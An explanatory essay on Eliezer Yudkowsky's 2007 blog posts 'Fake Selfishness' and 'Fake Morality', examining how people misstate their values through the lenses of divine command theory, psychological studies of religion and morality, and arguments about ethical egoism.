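# Yudkowsky's "Fake Selfishness" and "Fake Morality": how people misstate their own values

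## What are "Fake Selfishness" and "Fake Morality"?

*Fake Selfishness* (2007) and *Fake Morality* (2007) are short essays about people who misdescribe their own values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posted both on the blog Overcoming Bias on 8 November 2007. He was a cofounder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that the institute's chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. Overcoming Bias was a group blog, started in November 2006, about natural errors of human judgement such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of its posts, according to its *About* page.

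In *Fake Selfishness*, Yudkowsky claims that people who say they are purely selfish mostly do not live that way. They do what they already wanted to do, which often includes being kind to others, and then find a self-interested reason for it. His evidence is one conversation with a man who said he was purely selfish and that Yudkowsky should be too.

*Fake Morality* is about religious believers who hold that without God's rewards and punishments, nothing would stop people from murdering each other. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who dreads that prospect already objects to murder for some reason other than punishment. By comparison, nobody would dread the end of an arbitrary death threat against using the bathroom. Believers who lost their faith would therefore keep their sense of right and wrong. He closes by claiming that the considerations people treat as decisive in an argument show what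 they really care about, even when they are arguing for selfishness.

### How the posts came about

Neither essay began as a separate project. Yudkowsky had been posting on the blog every day since August 2007 because he suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster (*Overcoming Bias*, 2008, a page on his website). According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a biographical note from those years, he planned to turn the posts into a book. At the end of October, he wanted to write *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), about people who believe they have found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligent AI safe.

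The planned post came out five weeks late, and Yudkowsky explained the delay in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007). He had scheduled it for 31 October or 1 November (he gives both dates), but decided that readers first needed an example of experts getting wrong what a simple criterion implies. The best example he knew was the group selectionists in biology, who expected evolution to produce animals that restrain themselves for the good of their group. To explain their mistake he had to explain evolution, and the introductory material kept growing, so he repeatedly split it off into separate posts. "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" went up on 7 November. When he then sat down to write the planned post, he found that it needed another preliminary, and wrote *Fake Selfishness* and *Fake Morality* instead.

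Yudkowsky spent another four weeks on preliminary posts about evolutionary psychology, wishes that go wrong, and how enthusiasm for an idea feeds on itself. On 6 December he published an annotated list of all the preliminaries and postponed the main post, *Fake Utility Functions*, until "tomorrow". It appeared about ten hours later.

This history partly explains why a reader may find parts of the two essays thin. Yudkowsky wanted readers to see a certain mistake in familiar settings before he pointed it out in proposals for AI, rather than to survey religious ethics or the philosophy of egoism. When he reached the AI proposals, he reused the essays' titles, calling the argument for one proposal "a fake morality" and likening it to a prosocial argument for selfishness.

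Most people now find the essays under the heading "Fake Preferences", which dates from more than seven years after Yudkowsky posted them. Rob Bensinger edited Yudkowsky's posts into an ebook of more than 300 essays, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, and in *Announcement* (2015) gave its release date as 12 March 2015. Bensinger described the content as mostly unchanged and the order as the largest change. In *Fake Morality*, the edits affect little more than pronouns. The contents page of *Fake Preferences* lists seven essays. "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" comes before *Fake Selfishness* and *Fake Morality*, although Yudkowsky had posted it two weeks after them. *Fake Utility Functions* is fourth, and the remaining three essays are about the design of artificial minds.

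*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) is a good place to start because it argues against the most popular single principle, that everybody values happiness alone. Yudkowsky recalls surprising the futurist Greg Stock by saying he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, even if the pill were more fun than the science. He explains that he wants the discovery to be real as well as enjoyable, and that he has many such wants (art, love, freedom, friendship) which do not reduce to happiness or to each other. One sincere refusal is enough to refute the principle. But Yudkowsky only refused in conversation, and the essays that follow in the book give reasons to be wary of what people say about their own values, presumably including what he says about his.

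In *Ends*, his introduction to this part of the book, Bensinger describes "Fake Preferences" as a set of essays on failed attempts at theories of value. He distinguishes two ways people fall short. They often fail to act as they wish they would, as when a dieter eats cake, but they can also be wrong about what they wish. Someone may think they would like to be a perfectly selfish agent and then, given the chance, not like it at all. Bensinger worries that anyone who has to write down their goals, whether to design an AI, build an institution or choose a charity, will record their theory of what they want and leave out what they actually want. He adds that humanity has a poor record with such theories.

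### The basic terms

A *stated value* is what a person says motivates or justifies their conduct. An *operative value* is what actually guides their choices, whether or not they can name it. For example, a man might say he buys a newspaper to keep up with events, which is his stated value. But he turns straight to the crossword each morning and cancels his subscription when the paper drops it, which shows that the crossword was his operative value. These terms are not Yudkowsky's, but both essays depend on the distinction.

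A *terminal value* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something a person wants because it leads to something else. In Yudkowsky's example from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a shopper pockets the car keys in order to drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper takes the keys back out, having wanted them only as a means of getting it. English hides the distinction by using the same word for both kinds of value, so a brother can "want" to give his sick sister penicillin and "want" to save her life. Only the first want depends on what he believes penicillin will do. If he came to think it would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, but he would want her to live exactly as much as before.

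We can therefore roughly test whether a value is terminal or instrumental by removing its supposed consequence, at least in thought, and seeing whether the person still holds it. *Fake Morality* applies this test to the aversion to murder by removing the threat of divine punishment.

The test has a snag, which Yudkowsky raises himself. He would not save his sister if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her life does not thereby become a mere means; he simply cares about other things as well. To keep the accounts straight he turns to the idea of a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer the higher number. An outcome here is the whole result, so "sister recovers and Earth is gone" gets a single, very low number. An agent with a utility function rates each action by its expected utility:

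expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

Suppose a commuter assigns a utility of 10 to arriving dry with free hands, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to arriving soaked. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and taking it is worth 8, so the commuter takes it. If the chance of rain is 10 per cent, leaving it at home is worth 9, so the commuter leaves it. The commuter's utilities are the same in both cases, but the umbrella's instrumental value changes with the forecast.

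The definition does not require a utility function to be simple. It can have a term for each thing a person cares about. People do not strictly have utility functions, so the term is an idealisation when applied to them. Bensinger notes that human beings do not care about consequences consistently enough to have one. A person might, for instance, prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and no three numbers can represent those preferences.

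*Rationalisation* means finding reasons for a conclusion or act already settled on other grounds. In *Rationalization* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and some clues about which one it is. An honest inquirer goes through the clues and then writes down how likely it is that the diamond is in box B. A hired advocate writes "box B" at the bottom of the page first, then looks for clues to put above it. A couple does the same when they fall for a house's sea view and afterwards justify the choice to friends by citing the schools and the commute. Everything they say about the schools may be true, but it is still rationalisation because they had already settled on the house, which their friends can't tell from the list of reasons. The friends can test a reason by asking whether the couple would still buy the house if, say, the school closed, since a yes would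 mean that the school was not the reason.

### The shared pattern

Both essays make the same inference. Somebody claims that one principle accounts for everything they do or approve of. Applied consistently, the principle would cover a great many cases, but the person invokes it for only a few. Some other value, which the person acts on but hasn't stated, must have determined which ones. The believer in *Fake Morality* asks what would stop people from murdering if God did not punish them, but never asks what would stop them from eating pork. The man in *Fake Selfishness* has a self-interested reason ready for preaching selfishness to a stranger, but shows no sign of having looked for a more profitable way to spend the time. *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), a set of notes for an online discussion of the book, describes in its summary of *Fake Utility Functions* how people "smuggle" their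 other preferences into the choice of which acts to justify.

Applying a principle selectively is evidence of another motive only to the extent that the principle doesn't explain the selection. For example, a manager might say she cares only about cutting costs, then cancel the staff lunch but keep her own large office. This suggests that she also cares about the office, unless the lease has three years to run and moving out would save nothing, in which case cost alone explains both decisions. A critic therefore has to work out first what the principle alone would imply, which takes more effort than spotting an inconsistency.

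Inferring that someone has an unstated value does not show that they lack the stated one. The manager with a freely cancellable lease may care a good deal about costs, but not only about costs. Yudkowsky makes this point explicitly about happiness. A person who takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post values the reduction in pain, but it need not be the only result that matters, or even the main one. To show that all value reduces to happiness, he argues, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts, a standard he credits to Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, a philosopher and a biologist who wrote on altruism. Likewise, when people say that they are *purely* selfish or that *only* God restrains them, Yudkowsky calls the "purely" and the "only" fake.

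He also infers people's values from what they use to justify other things. If a father defends piano lessons because they raise school marks, this suggests that he takes marks to be the more basic good. This evidence is weaker, since people fit their arguments to their listeners, and the father may love music but be talking to a headteacher. Yudkowsky also considers how people behave. He compares a philosopher who argues for selfishness with one who argues for altruism, and says that the real altruist is whichever of them holds doors open for old ladies.

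### Lying, error and mistaken theory

"Fake" suggests deceit, and people do lie about their values. A dinner guest who leaves out of boredom but claims to have an early start the next day knows which value is behind the decision and states a different one.

People can also misstate their values through honest error. An employer may sincerely believe that she chose a candidate for his experience, when she actually chose him because he came from her home town. Yudkowsky regards this kind of error as normal. "We don't know what our own values are", he writes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, and he thinks people can find out only through a sort of error-prone archaeology, asking themselves what they would do if circumstances were different.

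A person can also be right about each of his particular motives but hold a mistaken theory of motives in general. He might say, truthfully, that he drove a neighbour to hospital because she was in pain and he wanted to help, then say an hour later that everybody acts from self-interest. His theory contradicts his own account of why he helped, and he may never have compared the two.

The essays are mostly about honest error and mistaken theory. The believer in *Fake Morality* is the clearest case of a mistaken theory, since he plainly feels horror at murder and says so, but is wrong about what that horror depends on. Yudkowsky does not accuse such people of pretending. When a self-described religious philosopher objected in the comments that the post caricatured believers, Yudkowsky answered that he had written "religious fundamentalists" for a reason, and that there are "sincerely religious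 people" who use the argument. The man in *Fake Selfishness* is harder to classify, because he holds a general theory of himself and Yudkowsky also suspects him of misremembering how he came to preach it. A single clear counterexample would refute the theory, but the suspicion concerns what the man was thinking before they met, and Yudkowsky had only his word for that.

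## Does fear of a world without divine punishment reveal an independent moral sense?

Many people think morality depends on God, though the share varies widely by country. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about 32,000 adults in 25 countries whether people need to believe in God to be moral and have good values. Ninety-nine per cent of Indonesians said yes, as did 94 per cent of Kenyans, 85 per cent of Indians, 31 per cent of Americans and 10 per cent of Swedes (Evans 2026, *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary*). The German share fell from 37 to 21 per cent in three years, while the Indian share has risen by 15 points since 2013.

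*Fake Morality* attacks a narrower view than the one Pew asked about. Pew did not ask about punishment, and someone might think belief in God is necessary to be moral because scripture teaches people what is right, or because prayer makes them kinder. Pew's figures are therefore at best an upper limit on how many people hold the view Yudkowsky attacks. Many believers reject even the broader claim. In 2024, 83 per cent of Poles told Pew that they believed in God, but a year later only 16 per cent said that belief was necessary to be moral.

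### The argument step by step

The bathroom threat in Yudkowsky's example comes from Omega, an imaginary being that can carry out any threat it makes. Omega will kill you if you ever enter a bathroom between 7 and 10 in the morning. You would be relieved if it withdrew the threat, whereas the believer is horrified at the loss of God's. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The thought of God no longer punishing murder horrifies some believers.
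2. People who avoid an act only because of a threat feel relief or indifference when the threat goes away.
3. So these believers have some objection to murder besides the threat.
4. An objection that does not depend on the threat would outlast it and could guide a person's choices.
5. So believers who lost their faith would still have some sense of right and wrong.

The comparison with pork rules out one objection to step 3, that believers would dread any lapse in God's enforcement. If morality were only reward and punishment, "what would stop people from eating pork?" should sound as alarming as the question about murder.

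In support of step 4, Yudkowsky writes that "the fear of losing a moral compass is itself a moral compass", and he tells believers not to do whatever they are afraid God may not punish them for doing. This rule works for murder but helps less with hard cases. A believer who can't decide whether to lie to a dying relative may feel no such fear about either choice.

Yudkowsky adds in *Fake Morality* that hell only deters people who already dislike burning, so the threat cannot be the source of all their values. This is true, but a dislike of burning is self-interest, so the first three steps are still needed to show that any of those values are moral.

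### Fear of other people

One commenter on *Fake Morality* objected that a neighbour who uses the bathroom more often harms nobody, whereas a neighbour who no longer fears God may murder you. A perfectly selfish believer would have good reason to fear that, but no reason to worry about his neighbour eating pork, which can't hurt him. Step 2 doesn't account for this selfish fear because Omega threatens only you, while the believer is asking about everybody.

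We can repair the argument by changing whom God threatens. Suppose God told one believer that he would no longer punish her but would still punish everyone else. If she had only feared her neighbours, she should be pleased, because she is freer and still protected from them. If the idea of killing someone still appals her, her aversion doesn't depend on God's threat. Or suppose God lifted the threat only on a remote island that she will never visit. If that troubles her, she cares what happens to strangers. Yudkowsky doesn't try either version, so his argument as written proves less than he says, although most believers probably wouldn't welcome a personal exemption.

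The pork comparison also rests on an assumption about how believers classify their own rules. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, recruited about 50 people from each of four religions and 50 secular people. They showed everyone 50 rules, ten from each religion and ten others, and asked whether judgements about each rule were moral or of some other kind. The researchers then grouped the rules that drew similar answers. The moral group contained the same eight rules for Jewish and secular participants, all about harm, justice or rights. Muslim participants, however, treated nine of the ten Muslim rules as moral, from a list that included eating only halal meat, praying five times a day and not leaving shoes upside down. Mormons did the same with seven of their ten. The main findings held when the team repeated the study with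 new participants.

Some believers, then, may see a food rule as a moral matter, and a world that ignored it might well trouble them. Levine and colleagues did not ask about dread, and a person can think two acts immoral but find only one of them horrifying. Still, Yudkowsky's contrast seems more likely to hold for some religions than for others.

### A conscience that needs help

Another commenter thought that many believers who talk about murder without God really mean "who will help me overcome the law of the flesh?" They disapprove of certain acts but doubt they could resist temptation alone. Similarly, a smoker who wants to quit might ask a friend to fine him for every cigarette, and he would be dismayed if the friend backed out.

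This objection is compatible with step 3, since the smoker already wants to stop. But it counts against Yudkowsky's assurance that a former believer can "simply" refrain from whatever he fears God may not punish. How much the threat adds to conscience is a factual question, and the best-known large-scale attempt to answer it is Shariff and Rhemtulla's *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* (2012). They combined surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries with official rates for ten crimes. With the other belief held constant, countries with more belief in hell had less crime, and countries with more belief in heaven had more. This pattern held individually for eight of the ten crimes, including homicide. The result for average crime also held after controlling for national income, inequality, imprisonment, dominant religion and several other factors.

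It is hard to conclude from this that fear of hell prevents crime. Shariff and Rhemtulla acknowledge that their data are correlational, and that national averages do not show whether the people who believe in hell are the ones who obey the law. Crime might also weaken faith, a possibility RAND's *Do Higher Crime Rates Cause a Decrease in Religiosity?* (2010) raised about earlier findings of this kind.

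The size of the effects is a further reason for caution. Measured in standard deviations (a unit of how much countries differ), the coefficients were −1.94 for hell and +1.96 for heaven. Together the two beliefs cannot explain more than 100 per cent of the variation in crime. If *r* is the correlation between them, this means that

1.94² + 1.96² − 2 × 1.94 × 1.96 × *r* ≤ 1

and so *r* must be at least 0.87. Belief in heaven and belief in hell therefore rise and fall together almost everywhere, and the result depends on the fairly small gap between them. Rees (2012), in *Does belief in a compassionate god increase murder rates?*, pointed out that the size of this gap treats very different countries alike. A country where 95 per cent believe in heaven and 50 per cent in hell gets the same score as one where the figures are 50 and 5. Rees found the idea intriguing but the data too problematic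 for strong conclusions.

Experiments can provide better evidence of cause. Shariff and Rhemtulla describe one in which Christians wrote for ten minutes about God or a human being, then had a chance to overpay themselves for solving anagrams. Those who wrote about God's forgiveness took nearly two dollars too much on average, compared with less than 50 cents among those who wrote about a punishing God or a human being. Writing about a punishing God did not reduce theft compared with a neutral group, but that group stole so little that there was almost nothing to reduce. The experiment is evidence that thinking about forgiveness can make people less honest. It leaves open whether thinking about punishment makes them more honest, and it tested only small thefts, which are far less serious than murder.

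### Divine punishment and divine command

A believer could also accept step 3 and deny that his objection to murder is independent of God. He may think murder is wrong because God forbids it, and that it would be just as wrong if God never punished anyone. The commandment would still stand without hell, so his horror at unpunished murder might be horror at people defying God.

*Divine command theory*, the philosophical version of this view, holds that acts are obligatory or wrong because God commands or forbids them. This is a claim about what makes acts wrong, not about what motivates people to avoid them. Adams (1979), in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified*, identified wrongness with being contrary to God's commands, but did not claim that this is what people mean by "wrong". By analogy, water is H₂O, but people recognised and wanted water long before anyone knew any chemistry. An atheist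 might likewise detest murder, and be right to, even if murder is wrong because God forbids it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does not refute divine command theory. But he was answering people who say that only reward and punishment keep us from murder, and a divine command theorist need not say that.

The classic challenge to the theory comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. If God forbids murder because it is wrong, then it was wrong before he forbade it. But if murder is wrong only because God forbids it, then he could apparently have made cruelty right by commanding it. Some theists answer that a perfectly good God could never command cruelty, and critics reply that the theory still implies that cruelty would be right if he did. In *Could God Love Cruelty?*, Callahan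 (2021) argues that even theists who put no moral restrictions on God's will should accept some logical limits on what could count as a morality, and that these limits greatly weaken the objection.

Psychologists have put versions of Socrates' question to children since the 1970s, when Elliot Turiel began asking them whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones by their fourth birthday. They typically say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

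Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality*, studied whether children think moral rules depend on God. They asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children, aged 10 to 16, about four moral rules and seven other religious rules. For each rule, they asked whether religious authorities could change it, whether it applied to outsiders, and whether the act's status depended on God's word. They put the same kinds of question to 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children, and asked 64 Calvinist children whether God's command could make a harmful act right. The children generally thought that moral rules also bound people of other religions and did not depend on God's word, but they did not think this about the other religious rules.

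This is much better evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion than the reaction to a lost threat, because the question removes the command as well as the punishment. Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, accepts part of that conclusion. He notes that over 90 per cent of the children thought moral offences wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. But only 40 per cent of the Mennonites' justifications, compared with 75 per cent of the Jewish children's, were about harm or injustice in the act itself. Kunzman concludes that the children's morality was "weakly" independent of religion, meaning that some of their moral knowledge came from elsewhere but religion could still shape their judgements. For instance, an 11-year-old Mennonite named Sam said repeatedly that stealing was wrong because God had forbidden it, but also that it would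 be wrong if God had never mentioned it. We can't tell from his second answer which consideration he would follow if they conflicted.

The interviewers did ask about conflict, by supposing that God had commanded stealing or murder. Kunzman considers that question incoherent for a believer whose God is good by definition. When an interviewer asked 17-year-old Faith whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, she replied, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know." Kunzman has a point, but a believer who finds such a command unthinkable must have some idea of goodness that rules it out.

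Reinecke and Solomon (2023), in *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, studied 129 younger children, all Americans aged 4 to 9. Each child heard about two characters who disagreed, for example over whether it is okay to stomp on someone's foot, and chose a side. The experimenter then asked whether God could make the opposite true and how sure the child was. The answers gave a score from 1 (certain that God could not) to 8 (certain that he could). On widely shared moral rules, both the 4- to 6-year-olds and the 7- to 9-year-olds scored well below the midpoint.

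The younger children, however, were about as confident that God could not change physical facts, such as germs being smaller than houses, as they were about moral rules, so they may have thought that nothing could be otherwise. Only the older children treated basic moral rules as harder for God to change than physical facts, and they had had more years of upbringing. Reinecke and Solomon also admit that children might have heard "could God?" as "would God?", which is Kunzman's difficulty again. They knew the religion of at least one parent for only about half of the sample.

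Reinecke and Horne (2018), in *People's (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs*, found that adults say basic moral truths cannot possibly change, yet also say that God could change them. They gave both answers regardless of their own religious views. Perhaps people have learned the phrase "God can do anything" without ever comparing it with their other convictions. If so, what adults say about God and morality is a poor guide to how they make moral judgements.

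A real passage of scripture may test believers better than an imaginary command. Yudkowsky describes a study that used one in a later post, *The Moral Void*. In 1966 the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren, aged 8 to 14, the biblical account of Joshua destroying Jericho and killing its men, women and children. He asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. Another 168 children read a matching story about a "General Lin" in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago.

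| Judgement | Joshua | General Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 66% | 7% |
| Partially disapproved | 8% | 18% |
| Totally disapproved | 26% | 75% |

Yudkowsky takes this to show that religion can act as an "off-switch" for morality. But Joshua is also a hero of the children's own national history, while General Lin is a foreigner, so loyalty to their people could explain some of the difference. Even so, the two columns fit Kunzman's weak independence rather well. Most children condemned General Lin's massacre, which they had no special reason to excuse, so they had a moral sense that needed no instruction from God about him. Most of them did not apply it to Joshua.

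None of these results can settle Socrates' question, because they concern what people judge to be wrong, not what makes it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that researchers in this field sometimes confuse the two.

### People who leave a religion

Religion might have instilled the aversion to murder. One commenter told Yudkowsky that he would find murder less horrible if he had grown up among the Yanomamo, an Amazonian people with a reputation for violence. A Christian commenter said that God imprints morality on everyone, so that an aversion to murder is itself God's word on the subject.

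Neither claim refutes the argument, because the argument is about what the aversion depends on now. People who learned French at school can still speak it after the school closes. If God imprinted a conscience on everybody, a believer who loses faith keeps it, just as Yudkowsky predicts. Upbringing matters more for the next generation. If religion had been teaching the aversion, they might never acquire it, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that they would.

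Yudkowsky predicts only that former believers will not lose *all* sense of moral direction, which allows for large changes. The religious philosopher who complained of caricature said that as an atheist he might still think murder wrong, but would care less about the sacred and would probably start to reject traditional sexual morality. A former Southern Baptist wrote that he had lost much of his sense of morality along with his faith, but that his daily conduct had not changed, and he was "still walking in the same direction" out of habit.

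Larger studies also suggest that people who leave religion keep part of their former outlook. The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, in *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), compared currently, formerly and never religious people on five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In samples of 312 and 957 people, the currently religious endorsed the foundations most, the never religious least, and the formerly religious came in between. Conduct seems to persist as well. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on research that tracked people from year to year and found that those who lost their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. The magazine noted that volunteering may be part of a person's identity whether or not they are religious.

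A more recent study, the conference poster *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), did not find the same moral differences. It gave 1,304 American adults a different questionnaire, about cooperative values such as family loyalty, heroism and deference, and the three groups did not differ significantly. This counts against the theory that religion leaves a lasting moral residue, but it fits Yudkowsky's view that conscience doesn't need one.

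Only 20 per cent of the former believers in that sample said they had ever been deeply committed. The rest are a weak test of his prediction, since someone who never relied much on God for a conscience would lose little moral restraint by leaving. A better test would start with believers who say that only God restrains them, and follow those who later stop believing.

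## Are people who call themselves purely selfish mistaken about their motives?

The believer in *Fake Morality* thinks the threat of divine punishment keeps him good. The man in *Fake Selfishness* thought he was purely selfish, and Yudkowsky tried to talk him out of it with a few questions.

### The conversation

Yudkowsky began by comparing the man to religious people whose scripture tells them to stone unbelievers, but who would rather be nice and find a religious justification for being nice. He thought a philosophy of selfishness had just as little effect on how people behave, but the man disagreed.

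Yudkowsky then asked why a selfish man would want other people to be selfish, when he could exploit altruists. The man answered that a selfish Yudkowsky would see that it was in his interest to do productive work, rather than pass laws that infringed on the man's property. This reason was self-interested, but it didn't apply to Yudkowsky, who was already a libertarian and opposed such laws. Because he thought of himself as an altruist, he had also turned down better pay for a job that he expected to benefit many people, including the man. Converting him to selfishness would probably have left the man worse off.

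Yudkowsky also asked whether preaching was the most selfish thing the man could be doing with his time. This point is weaker, because someone who cares only about himself can still be lazy, misjudge his opportunities or enjoy an argument. He can waste time without spending it on others.

Yudkowsky most wanted to know whether the man had set out to be selfish and worked out that preaching was the best way to do it, or had first wanted converts and then looked for a way they would benefit him. The man replied, "You may be right about that last part."

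In "Fake Selfishness", a man who calls himself purely selfish urges Yudkowsky to become selfish too, saying that Yudkowsky would then not support laws that infringe on his property. Yudkowsky asks whether he wanted to convert people first and looked for a selfish reason afterwards, and the man concedes that he may be right. This is good evidence that the stated reason was a rationalisation, but poor evidence that the man was an altruist, because Yudkowsky never found out his real motive. People also want converts because they like winning arguments or want like-minded company, and those motives are as self-interested as protecting one's property.

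### Preaching egoism

*Psychological egoism* is the claim that every person's ultimate aim is always their own welfare. *Ethical egoism* is the claim that each person ought to pursue their own welfare above all. The man was preaching ethical egoism. He claimed that his own ultimate aim was always his own welfare, but he can't have believed this of everybody, or he would have had no reason to urge Yudkowsky to become selfish. The conversation therefore tests whether one ethical egoist lives by his theory. Even if he doesn't, the theory could be true, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking is dangerous.

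The philosopher Brian Medlin raised Yudkowsky's first question fifty years earlier, in a 1957 paper that Hauptli (2013) quotes at length in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*. Medlin thought the question did count against the theory, because an egoist who wins over his audience harms himself: they will then seek their own advantage at his expense. He considered the reply that converts who understood their long-term interests would do no harm, which is roughly what the man told Yudkowsky. He also considered the reply that the pleasure of preaching might outweigh the harm, but a doctrine that is safe to spread only in special circumstances does not seem to be a principle for everyone.

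Medlin's main argument starts from the claim that people state their ultimate moral principles to express what they want and to get others to want it too. An egoist who tells both Tom and Dick to look after themselves regardless of anyone else is therefore expressing a wish for each of them to come out on top. Those wishes conflict, so they can't guide anybody's conduct. Hospers (1961), in *Baier and Medlin on ethical egoism*, replied that the egoist need only hope that each man *tries* to come out on top, as an impartial spectator at a game might.

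The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defends the egoist with a similar comparison. A chess player can think her opponent would be wise to attack and still hope he doesn't. But the entry concedes that an ethical egoist is unlikely to recommend egoism to others. That concession is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, because if egoists have little reason to recommend egoism, we can ask why this one did.

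### Rand and Stirner

Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had picked an easy target. In a later online discussion of the post, one wrote that the selfishness it described resembled nothing in the literature of philosophical egoism and did not even match what a follower of the novelist Ayn Rand might believe. The reader recommended the nineteenth-century German philosopher Max Stirner.

Stirner could easily have answered the question about preaching by saying that he did it because he wanted to. In *The Ego and Its Own* (1844), he writes that he loves people because love makes him happy, and that he would spread his thoughts whatever harm came of them. But an egoism that allows whatever the egoist enjoys, including kindness, gives him little reason to change his behaviour, which was Yudkowsky's opening complaint.

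Rand's egoism is stricter. *Egoism in Rand and Stirner* describes her as making selfishness a virtue and self-sacrifice the ultimate vice. She must therefore have rejected psychological egoism, because self-sacrifice would be impossible if nobody could act against their own interest. Michael Huemer's reconstruction of her argument in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* also has conclusions about what everyone *should* do.

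A follower of Rand can also be kind without hypocrisy. Cato Unbound's *Omitting Practical Wisdom* (2010), part of a symposium on her ethics, describes the heroes of her novels as generous, kind and forgiving. According to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Ethical Egoism*, Rand thought it absurd to say that a husband who spends a fortune to cure his wife does so entirely for her sake. She seems right, since he wants his wife's company. But if he would pay just as much knowing that they would never meet again, her company could not be his reason, and calling the payment selfish would make the word apply to anything he cared about.

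### Can self-interest explain everything?

Stretching the word in this way is also the easiest way to defend psychological egoism. The classic objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, is that people benefit from things only because they want those things for their own sake. Somebody who didn't care about hockey would get nothing out of playing it. Likewise, somebody who enjoys helping others must already want them to do well, so her own enjoyment can't be her only aim.

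The egoist can accept this about hockey, since wanting to play is a desire about oneself. He can also accept that a helper must want something besides her own enjoyment, but deny that she wants the other person's good. She may want to be the one who helps because it makes her feel powerful. Butler's argument therefore shows that people want particular things, but not that anyone wants another person's welfare.

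A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others is harder for an egoist to explain. The egoist may say that the soldier could not have lived with the guilt. This might be true of some soldiers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no reason to believe it of all of them, and a soldier may feel such guilt only if he wanted to do right. Or the egoist may say that the soldier pursued his own interest because he did what he most wanted. By that standard, a soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade is no more selfish than one who jumps on it himself, and no behaviour could count against the theory.

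Some egoists retreat to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism". On this view, people rarely act unselfishly, and do so mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when the act benefits their friends, family or favourite causes. This is empirically plausible, according to the entry, so someone who claims to be *mostly* selfish might well be right.

The test questions in a footnote to *Fake Selfishness* are aimed at people who say "purely". Each one takes away a selfish explanation for a decent answer:

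- **Would you die to save the human species?** An egoist could say yes because he belongs to the species and would die with it. Yudkowsky therefore lets him choose between dying now to save the Earth and living in comfort for one more year before dying along with it. If he would die now, he is giving up a year of life for a world he will never see. He might still say that guilt would ruin the year.
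- **Would you rather stub your toe, or have a stranger horribly tortured for fifty years?** Yudkowsky adds that you will never know about the torture, which removes any later guilt or distress. He includes this case because many people feel more concern for one person than for the whole Earth. A person who picks the toe cares at least slightly about the stranger, though a stubbed toe is a very low price.
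- **Would you steal a thousand dollars from Bill Gates if nobody could ever find out?** This one is for selfish libertarians. Secrecy removes the fear of prison or disgrace, and Gates would hardly miss the money, so sympathy is an unlikely reason to refuse. That leaves respect for property as a principle, or a wish to avoid guilt.

All three are hypothetical, and people may flatter themselves when they answer. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) describes experiments in which the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked people to predict how they and their peers would act in situations with moral or altruistic overtones. They then compared these predictions with the behaviour of participants who actually faced the choice. People were fairly accurate about their peers but consistently overestimated how much moral concerns would influence their own behaviour.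 So a man who says he would stub his toe is probably telling the truth, but we should be less sure of one who says he would die for the Earth.

### The two philosophers

In *Fake Morality*, Yudkowsky looks at the reasons people give as well as what they say they would do. One of his two philosophers recommends selfishness because people who set out to improve society meddle in their neighbours' affairs and make everyone unhappy. This philosopher advises taking the best-paid job, on the theory that the market pays most for the work that benefits society most. The other recommends altruism because it benefits the altruist. This philosopher argues that generous people are happier and that life resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. The best strategy in the repeated game is to cooperate first and then copy the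 other player.

Judging by their reasons, the defender of selfishness cares about everybody, while the defender of altruism cares about himself. This *order of justification*, in which one value supports another, is a clue to what a person values, as it was when the father defended piano lessons by the school marks they bring. If the defender of selfishness learned that selfishness made society miserable, then by his own reasoning he ought to stop recommending it. Medlin called such a person the "hypothetical egoist" and thought him "very likely an unwitting utilitarian" who wrongly believes that general happiness will grow if everyone looks after himself.

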